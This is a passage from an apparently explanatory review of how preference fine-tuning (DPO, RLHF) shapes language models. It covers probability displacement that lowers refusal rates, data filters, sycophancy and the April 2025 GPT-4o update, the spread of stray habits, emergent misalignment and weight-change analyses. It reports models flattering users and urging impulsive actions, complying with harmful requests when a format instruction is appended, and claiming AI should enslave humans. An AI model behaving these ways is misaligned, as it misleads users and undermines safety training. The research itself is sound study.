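| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None among the largest gains |

In the last row, the drop did little harm because the probability went to other ways of writing "yes", such as one without the capital letter. In the harmful cases, the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. Probabilities can fall without any of the causes others had proposed, which were models that were too small, interference between training examples, and the supervised stage before DPO. They fell with only one training prompt, and also in base models without supervised fine-tuning.

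The researchers then tried to train chat models to refuse unsafe requests, a more realistic task. Each model wrote two responses to every request in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts. Another model labelled which responses were refusals, and these counted as better. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them. Training on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. These figures are for the training prompts, and the rates fell similarly on new ones.

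The models already refused most of the time, so over 70% of the pairs had two refusals. These responses are similar, like "No" and "Never", so pushing down the rejected one makes refusing less likely in general, and the upward push on the preferred one doesn't always make up for it. Training only on pairs with two non-refusals caused the same problem. The result is surprising because the training had no competing goal, such as being helpful, that could have led the models to comply.

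### Finding the harmful pairs

To find out which pairs cause the trouble, Razin and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which training can move each final list freely. This led to a measure they call the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Write S_w for the sum of the network's final lists over all the token positions of the preferred response, and S_l for the same sum over the rejected one. Then

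CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

The first term is large when the two responses have similar lists, in which case lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the preferred one's. The second term measures how strongly training on the preferred response raises its own probability. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred response should lose. If S_w is (3, 1) and S_l is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If S_l is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4.

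For three models, the researchers sorted preference pairs by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the range, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the preferred responses gained probability when the model trained on the lowest-scoring pairs, and lost more with every step up in score. Two simpler measures didn't predict the losses: how much editing would turn one response into the other, and a comparison of only the last list of each response.

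Scores tend to be higher when the rejected response is longer, because the lists for different responses usually point in broadly similar directions and a longer response adds more of them. So for the refusal task, the researchers adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

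The filter takes little compute, since the network processes each pair only once. But it discards at least 85% of the pairs, which would waste much of the raters' work if people had rated them. Which pairs it should discard also depends on the model, since a pair that is safe for one may be harmful for another. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following without any such filter, so displacement may usually be harmless there.

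### Weakening the downward push

Another remedy keeps all the pairs and tries to limit the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland proposed running supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more probable, so lowering their probability later does less damage to other responses. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained only on the preferred responses. After four passes of DPO, its answers won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3. After six passes, the figures were 67% and 54%.

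A more recent remedy reduces the downward push on a rejected response once that response is already unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by

g = σ(α(s − τ))

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the response's tokens. With their settings of α = 50 and τ = 0.1, g is 0.99 when the average token has a probability of 0.2, 0.5 when it has 0.1, and 0.08 when it has 0.05. Below that, the downward push nearly disappears. The gap between the two responses also grows more slowly, so the loss keeps pushing the preferred response up for longer.

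They compared this with other methods on the 410-million-weight Pythia model and Anthropic-HH. IPO and Cal-DPO both steer training towards a fixed target so that the gap doesn't grow without limit, while DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term for all pairs alike. These are the changes in log-probability since supervised fine-tuning:

| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
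|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

A change of −11.90 makes a response about 150,000 times less likely, and +1.17 makes it about three times more likely. Plain DPO separated the two responses well but made almost all the responses the researchers measured less likely. Training on both responses first reduced this drop somewhat for unrelated responses, consistent with Ren and Sutherland's account, but not for the preferred ones.

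The gate had the best figures in the last two columns, though Cal-DPO came close without it. Mouiche and Bahi also tested models with up to 7 billion weights and found that gating consistently helped the preferred responses. However, one version needed different thresholds for different models and datasets. The work is a recent preprint. Also, higher probabilities for the preferred responses in a dataset don't guarantee that a model writes better answers.

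### Whose answers should raters compare?

Developers can also reduce squeezing by using on-policy pairs, in which the current policy has just written both responses. Those responses are usually fairly likely under the policy. In an off-policy pair, the responses come from another model, from people or from an earlier version of the policy. Olmo 3's training, for example, used pairs of answers from a large and a small Qwen model. The policy may be very unlikely to write either response in an off-policy pair, so the rejected one is often the kind for which squeezing is worst.

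The difference shows up in the four toothache answers. Each column gives the probabilities after one update of size 1 that pushes down a different answer:

| Answer | Before | Pliers pushed down | Pharmacist pushed down | Dentist pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "See a dentist this week" | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.877 | 0.595 |
| "Ask a pharmacist" | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.280 |
| "Clove oil" | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.113 |
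| "lol just get the pliers" | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

Pushing down the leading answer spreads its probability over all the others. Pushing down the second most likely answer still lowers the probability of the less likely ones, so on-policy data doesn't remove the problem. But the policy would write an answer like the pliers one in only 1% of samples, while an off-policy dataset could contain such an answer for every prompt.

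Ren and Sutherland think this is one reason other groups have found that DPO works better with on-policy pairs. They add that PPO's loss automatically avoids pushing hard on responses that have become improbable. But on-policy ratings cost more, because the policy changes during training and its earlier responses gradually become off-policy.

The refusal experiment shows the risk of using only on-policy data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written both answers in every pair, and its refusal rate still fell by more than half. When Razin and colleagues instead used responses written by various other models and labelled by people, the preferred responses gained probability and the refusal rate didn't fall. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often alike, and similar pairs cause displacement. A good pair therefore needs a rejected answer that the policy might write and a clear difference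 between the two answers. Sampling both answers from the policy helps only with the first requirement.

Negative updates can also cause harm in GRPO, even though its responses are on-policy. Ren describes work with Wenlong Deng and others on mathematical problems, where a wrong answer often contains correct steps. Because every token in an answer gets the same advantage, GRPO pushes those steps down too, which can make correct answers containing them less likely. The researchers estimated which tokens in the wrong answers were causing this and left them out of the downward push. This raised the average scores of several Qwen2.5 models on mathematics benchmarks.

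## Which habits spread to prompts nobody rated?

Developers need the effect of ratings to spread to other prompts, because people can rate responses to only a tiny fraction of what users will ask. But developers can't choose exactly what spreads. It may be the skill they wanted, or a habit that happened to be common in highly rated responses.

### Instructions in French and questions about code

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned InstructGPT almost entirely on English instructions, with only a tiny share of the data in other languages or about code. Contractors generally skipped prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. InstructGPT could still answer questions about code, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with more story assignments, while InstructGPT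 wrote the story. When asked what a list was for in a piece of code, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, and InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, but not quite correctly.

GPT-3 could do both tasks with more careful prompting, and without it still answered the code question about half the time. So the French and the programming came from pre-training, and the tendency to treat a prompt as a request is what spread. The evidence for this is thin. Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts to illustrate the point and did not measure how often it held. InstructGPT also often replied in English to instructions in other languages. Before any training on ratings, it had learned to imitate answers written by contractors, and these examples aren't enough to separate the effects of the two stages.

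The toxicity tests also suggest that InstructGPT learned to do what the prompt asked, rather than to be polite in general. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two were about equal, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. A model that had learned to be polite should have been less toxic than GPT-3 in all three cases.

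The developers of OLMo 2 published its preference data and the model from before DPO. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared the 7-billion-weight model before and after DPO. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 53.8% to 72.5%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 65.2% to 70.9%. The share of harmless requests it refused fell from 14.4% to 6.8%. These benchmarks test spread less well than French did for InstructGPT, because the preference data may contain similar prompts.

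### Longer answers and bold headings

Raters are known to prefer long answers in many sets of ratings. This preference may be partly justified, since a longer answer can contain more. Researchers have to hold length constant to find out what else raters like.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracted one response's list from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then described each difference with 32 features, of which about four were active in a typical pair. A language model looked at examples and gave each feature a description. Finally, a logistic regression estimated how each feature z affected the chance that response A won:

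P(A wins) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

Here ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Without the length term, features that amount to length appeared among the predictors. With it, these were some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
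| Anthropic-HH | Helps with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| Anthropic-HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | A joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 |

LMArena is a public website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. Its voters dislike refusals, while the Anthropic-HH raters prefer them when a request is violent or illegal. Developers commonly mix the two datasets, which gives the model contradictory signals.

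A mild preference in the ratings can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose formatted answers beat equally good plain ones 59.5% of the time. That corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.595/0.405) ≈ 0.385. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the odds of a formatted answer over a plain one grow by a factor of exp(0.385/β), which is about 1.5 when β = 1 and 47 when β = 0.1.

Xiao and Aranguri found both habits in OLMo 2. After DPO, it put section titles in bold and wrote longer replies to short greetings such as "Hi". A greeting needs little explanation, so the model seems to have learned to write more even when it has nothing to add. GPT-4o had graded the responses, so these habits did not come from human raters.

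### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is wrong or unwarranted. An obvious explanation is that raters reward it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues tested this on the part of Anthropic-HH in which raters judged helpfulness. They described each pair of responses with 23 features and used Bayesian logistic regression to predict which response the rater chose. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of a response being preferred. Raters also favoured truthful responses, all else equal.

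Newer work suggests the effect is smaller and less consistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how validating the preferred and rejected responses were in three datasets, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), Anthropic-HH and Community Alignment. Its grader also considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. The paper also cites a study of four datasets by Cheng and colleagues, in which preferred responses were sycophantic slightly more often than rejected ones.

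These results don't rule out the ratings as a cause. The formatting example shows how much optimisation can magnify a small preference, and a reward model that learns to reward agreement from cases where the user was right may also reward it where the user is wrong. But the results suggest that a developer would have to look for the problem in particular kinds of conversation rather than in the average.

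Written instructions to raters can create habits too. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their guidelines, which told contractors to reward humility about what a model knows. Contractors may have favoured hedged answers, which the reward model then learned to score highly. The raters in Anthropic-HH tended to prefer answers with less hedging, as the table shows.

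### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users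 sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The weights matter because the signals can conflict. OpenAI's posts give no figures, so this example uses invented ones. A user describes a risky plan, and the reference model is equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one. The primary reward scores the frank answer 0.6 higher, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 1.0 higher.

| Weight of primary reward | Weight of thumbs reward | Lead of the frank answer | Flattering answers at the optimum, β = 0.1 |
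|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.28 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 60% |

Neither reward changed its judgement of either answer. The model would still become flattering, because the total now slightly favours flattery.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop it. Automated evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. A small number of users tried it in a trial and seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead. The trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It probably had the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both record what users like at the moment.

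By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with GPT-4o. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's two accounts differ in emphasis. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and describes learning from thumbs ratings as existing practice, while the later post presents the thumbs-based reward as an addition. In a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who had worked on InstructGPT, said he thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the change the signal caused.

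### Traits that nobody targeted

To see what ordinary preference data does to other traits, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B, with 1.4 to 7 billion weights, on about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. Each model first went through SFT on the preferred responses. From there, the researchers trained one copy with PPO and another with DPO. They tested five traits at each stage:

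| Trait | Test | Change after PPO or DPO | Where most of it arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continue about 1,200 openings that easily lead to toxic text | None clear | – |
| Stereotypes | Agree or disagree with 1,152 biased statements | Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80% | SFT |
| Recognising wrongdoing | Judge 983 descriptions of immoral acts | Share missed fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | Both stages contributed |
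| Truthfulness | Answer 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy fell by 25% on average | SFT |
| Privacy | Keep 1,800 pieces of information secret | Leaks rose by 12% on average | PPO and DPO |

For stereotypes and truthfulness, most of the harm came from imitating preferred responses rather than comparing them with rejected ones. Toxicity rose slightly after SFT, which imitates the preferred responses, including the toxic ones. It fell again after PPO and DPO, which compare preferred responses with rejected ones, because the rejected response is usually the more toxic of the two. A toxicity detector flagged 5.7% of the preferred responses and 8.6% of the rejected ones.

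Li and colleagues suggest that the models agreed with more stereotypes because they had become sycophantic, but the models may simply have become more likely to say "Yes". In the stereotype test, the bias score is the share of statements to which the model answers "Yes". In the test of wrongdoing, the researchers asked whether an act was against human morality, and since every act was wrong, "Yes" was always correct. A tendency to say "Yes" would make a model look more prejudiced on the first test and more ethical on the second. Including harmless acts in the second test would have helped distinguish this tendency from a better moral sense.

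The effect of preference fine-tuning on a given trait can also differ between studies. Li and colleagues' models got worse on TruthfulQA, but InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on it about twice as often as GPT-3. The two studies used different training data, and Li and colleagues' 2024 tests were multiple choice.

### A word, a trait or a character

The smallest habit on record may be ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin", which became 175% more common in its answers after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. "Gremlin" became 52% more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". On average, the word appeared about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in other responses.

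OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher. That reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. When a rare word's frequency grows by the same proportion in both cases, its logit rises by nearly the same amount. The two-weight model of hedging would behave this way if both kinds of prompt depended on the same weight and the Nerdy prompt only set a higher starting level.

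The habit then spread by a second route, because developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the habit. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI does not say that the Nerdy reward came from human ratings, so the case shows how a rewarded habit spreads but not that human raters preferred answers with these creatures.

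Xiao and Aranguri found that during DPO, OLMo 2 learned to comply with some harmful requests when another instruction was added, which nobody had intended to teach. Before DPO, the model almost never complied with the harmful requests they tested. Afterwards it still refused them when they stood alone, but complied 7.63% of the time when they ended with a harmless instruction about format, such as a word limit. Other added instructions had a similar effect, including ones unrelated to the request. So unlike the goblins, this habit isn't tied to one phrase, but it isn't a general willingness to do harm either.

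Training can also change a model's character more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without saying so. On unrelated questions, the resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was equally flawed, so what the code implied about the assistant's intentions must have mattered. That model learned by imitating examples, through supervised fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect in reasoning models using reinforcement learning, which trains with rewards. Neither experiment used human ratings, and both taught the bad behaviour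 on purpose. They show that narrow training can have broad effects, but not how often ordinary ratings do this.

The habits that spread in these three cases range from narrow to broad, and the training method doesn't explain the difference. Rewards spread a single word in one case and a malicious character in another. The GPT-4o update falls somewhere in between, since validating doubts and urging impulsive actions share little wording but could both come from a general tendency to please.

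### Tracing a habit back to the ratings

OpenAI could search for goblins because it already knew the word, but researchers studying human ratings often don't know what to look for. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) summarises a preference dataset as written principles, which AI annotators then help to evaluate. Movva and colleagues' features serve the same purpose. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the features predicted raters' choices with a score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. In one dataset, raters had explained some of their choices, and 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, versus 33.3% for inactive features picked at random.

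The features capture much of what the ratings contain, but not all of it. They are correlated with raters' choices and may not cause them. If bold headings usually accompany better organised answers, raters may be choosing the organisation. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn to use a feature whether or not raters were choosing it. They also used the features to relabel the LMArena examples in which voters had voted against refusing a harmful request, which improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% with no loss of general performance.

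A reward model may still not learn a feature of the ratings. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo label 19 features in the conversations of Anthropic-HH and compared a reward model from before training on that dataset with one from after. With other features held equal, the earlier model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, while the later model scored it 2.09 points higher. The later model also added 0.81 points for eloquence, less than the earlier model had. It still scored the response that people had rejected higher in 26% of pairs, including 8% that the earlier model had got right. Some of these ratings may be doubtful, since GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on only 34% of the pairs that both reward models got wrong.

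The most direct check is to change the suspect examples and train again. Xiao and Aranguri did this for the harmful compliance in OLMo 2. They ran responses through the model from before DPO and averaged the lists of numbers that one of its layers produced. For a preference pair, they subtracted the average for the rejected response from the average for the preferred one:

v_pair = a(preferred) − a(rejected)

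They calculated the change in behaviour the same way, subtracting the average for refusals from before DPO from the average for harmful answers from after it. They then ranked all 378,341 pairs by the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the behaviour's difference, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. If the behaviour's difference is (3, 1), a pair with a difference of (2, 1) scores 0.99 and a pair with (−1, 2) scores −0.14.

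The highest-ranked pairs were mostly harmful requests where the "better" response complied and the "worse" one refused. Xiao and Aranguri removed such pairs, or swapped their labels, and repeated the whole DPO stage. They did the same with pairs chosen by other methods. These are the rates of harmful answers, which started at 7.63%:

| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
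|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Similar gradients | 3.75% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| A language model's toxicity ratings | 3.48% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Similar differences inside the model | 5.13% | 2.86% | 1.66% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that their own method ranked highest, 8% of the dataset, cut harmful answers by 63%, so those pairs helped cause the behaviour. When only 3,000 pairs were removed, the other two methods worked better. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also reduced harmful answers, so part of the benefit of swapping didn't depend on which pairs were chosen. Swapping lowered the GSM8K score from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever method chose the pairs. Removing pairs didn't have this effect.

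Li and colleagues also used influence functions, which approximate the effect of giving one training example more weight, to estimate how much each example contributed to the traits they measured. The estimates mostly matched what people would expect from reading the examples, but Li and colleagues did not check them by retraining the model without those examples. Outsiders can rarely run that check because it requires the preference data and the model from before the preference stage. Xiao and Aranguri write that OLMo is the only recent, competitive open model family released with both. They retrained an OLMo model to check only one behaviour, and they haven't tested whether their method works for RLHF with a separate reward model.

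## What changes inside the network?

When developers publish a model's weights from before and after preference fine-tuning, anyone can subtract one set from the other. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, did this for public models trained with seven methods, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights did not change. Supervised fine-tuning usually left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

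| Model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |

The claim that reinforcement learning changes about 5% to 30% of a model's weights comes from these results. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) gives the same range, but it covers the same methods and many of the same models, so it adds little independent evidence.

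In the 8-billion-weight Tulu model, the small share of weights that DPO changed still came to about 1.5 billion. These were spread fairly evenly over all the layers, except that the small normalisation layers, which rescale the lists of numbers, hardly changed. The changes also didn't reduce to a few simple patterns. The matrices of changes had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, although almost any scattering of small changes would give a high rank.

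Mukherjee and colleagues think the updates were sparse mainly because the training text was close to what the model already wrote. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made almost no difference to the sparsity. Many of these comparisons used models from different developers, who may also have chosen different learning rates and training lengths.

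### Changes too small to store

Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If an update changes a weight by less than about 1/256 of its value, the stored number usually stays the same.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many weights change at each step of GRPO training on mathematics, in models of up to 7 billion weights. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the stored values stayed the same because they are rounded. The learning rate was 0.000003, and with the usual optimiser, a weight typically moves by no more than about that much in one step. A weight of 0.016 has to move by about 0.00006 before its rounded value changes,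 which takes about 20 steps in the same direction. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so these small steps can add up, but the network calculates its answers with the rounded copy.

If rounding causes the sparsity, more precise storage should remove it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in float32, a format with about seven significant digits. The sparsity disappeared, and the resulting models performed just as well.

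Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also found a problem with the original count. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, whatever their size. By that rule, a weight that grew from 0.00001 to 0.00002 would count as unchanged even though it had doubled. Zhu and colleagues used a threshold relative to each weight's size, and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged in a set of mostly newer models, while SFT left 0.6% to 19% unchanged. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than SFT, but in some models it changed well over half.

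Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. The precise copy accumulates small steps, so a weight that kept moving in one direction would eventually change enough to show after rounding. They compared five models that different teams had trained from the same starting model, with different data and methods. The visible changes fell on the same weights more often than chance would predict. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two models changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. This extra overlap disappeared when the researchers rotated parts of the network in a way that preserved its outputs. The location of the changes therefore seems to depend on how pre-training arranged the weights.

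That work used automatic checks of the answers as rewards, not human ratings. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar overlap with DPO, where two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. The 5% to 30% figure is best read as the share of weights whose changes were large enough to remain after rounding and exceed the counting threshold. The other weights may also have received a training signal.

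### How small changes add up

A small change to each weight can have a large effect because the network adds up thousands of products. Suppose a logit is the sum of 4,096 products, each an input of 1 or −1 times a weight of about 0.016 in size. Training changes each weight by 0.0004, or 2.5%. If every change has the same sign as its input, the logit rises by 4,096 × 0.0004 ≈ 1.64, which multiplies the token's odds by about 5. If only a fifth of the weights change, the logit still rises by 0.33 and the odds by 39%.

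For an unrelated prompt, the signs of the inputs match those of the weight changes no better than chance, so most of the products cancel and the logit typically moves by only about 0.026. The same weight changes can therefore strongly affect one kind of prompt and barely affect another.

Comparing the old and new weights as whole lists would not reveal this, because their cosine similarity would be about 0.9997 out of a possible 1. A real network has many layers, and a change in one alters the inputs to the next. The effect also grows as the model writes, because a different first token can lead to a different answer.

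### A study of toxic text in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how such small changes, made by DPO, reduce toxicity in GPT-2 medium. This model has about 355 million weights, far fewer than current chat models.

As GPT-2 reads a text, it keeps a running list of 1,024 numbers for each token, and each of its 24 layers adds something to that list. Part of every layer consists of 4,096 neurons. Neuron i has two lists of its own, a key k and a value v, and the neurons together change the running list x as follows:

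x ← x + Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = g(kᵢ · x)

The function g gives roughly zero when its input is negative, so a neuron adds its value list when the running list matches its key and adds almost nothing otherwise. The number mᵢ is called the neuron's activation.

Lee and colleagues first looked for toxicity in the running list. They took 561,808 online comments that people had labelled toxic or not, and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the average list from the last layer. It classified 94% of unseen comments correctly. The probe's weights also form a list of 1,024 numbers, which points in the direction that distinguishes toxic text from other text. The researchers then selected the 128 neurons whose value lists pointed closest to that direction. Many of the tokens that these value lists made more likely were swear words and insults.

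A probe can find a direction that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested whether these directions affected the output. They had GPT-2 continue 1,199 openings that tend to lead to toxic text, and an automatic detector gave the continuations an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer's list cut the score to 0.245, and subtracting a single neuron's value list cut it to 0.305.

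Next they trained the model with DPO on pairs of responses that no person had rated. The prompts were sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2's ordinary continuation counted as the better response, and a continuation steered towards toxicity counted as the worse one. The researchers made 24,576 such pairs, but training levelled off after about 6,000. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, with little loss in the quality of ordinary text.

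The value lists of the toxic neurons had hardly changed. Throughout the network, the old and new weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99. But the toxic neurons activated less because the running list that reached them was different.

For example, suppose a neuron's key is (1, −1) and the running list is (5.0, 4.6). Their dot product is 0.4, so the neuron is active. If training shifts the running list to (4.7, 4.8), the dot product becomes −0.1 and the neuron adds almost nothing. Its key and value haven't changed, and a different prompt could still activate it.

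In GPT-2, the shift came from tiny changes to the value lists of many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons had slightly negative activations on the test prompts, so each change to a value list moved the running list slightly in the opposite direction. Together, the changes moved it away from the toxic neurons' keys. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic neurons instead of removing them.

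### How much the toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the improvement came from the toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium and three newer models with up to 8 billion weights. Lee also co-wrote this study.

The researchers took each original model and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, leaving everything else alone. If quieter toxic neurons were the whole explanation, this would have reduced toxicity as much as DPO did. They then did the same for a much larger set, which contained every neuron whose contribution had moved away from the toxic direction. These are the toxicity scores:

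| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons adjusted | Larger set adjusted | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only about 3% in Llama. The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. Some neurons whose value lists pointed towards toxicity became less active, and some whose value lists pointed away from it became more active. Just over half of all neurons moved the output away from toxicity, and the others moved the output slightly towards it.

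The larger set came close to DPO's effect or exceeded it, which is not very surprising because the researchers had chosen neurons that moved in the helpful direction and left out the ones that worked against them. Yang and colleagues ran a stronger test that used only what was known before DPO. They changed the activations of about half the neurons in each original model by 1%, raising or lowering each according to whether its value list pointed towards or away from toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did, without changing the weights, although the text matched the Wikipedia reference passages slightly less well.

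The two studies reach different conclusions about the mechanism, but in both, DPO hardly changed the neurons' value lists. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as thinly masked. Both studies used small models trained on artificial pairs that differed in one obvious way. A single direction may also be too simple a measure of toxicity. When Yang and colleagues used three directions for GPT-2, a neuron could count as toxic on one and the opposite on another.

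The counts of changed weights cover much larger models, such as the 70-billion-weight Tulu, but they don't show what the changes do. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes changes to a model's internal representations as depending on the training objective, so an account of toxicity under DPO may not apply to other behaviours or methods.

### Suppression and deletion

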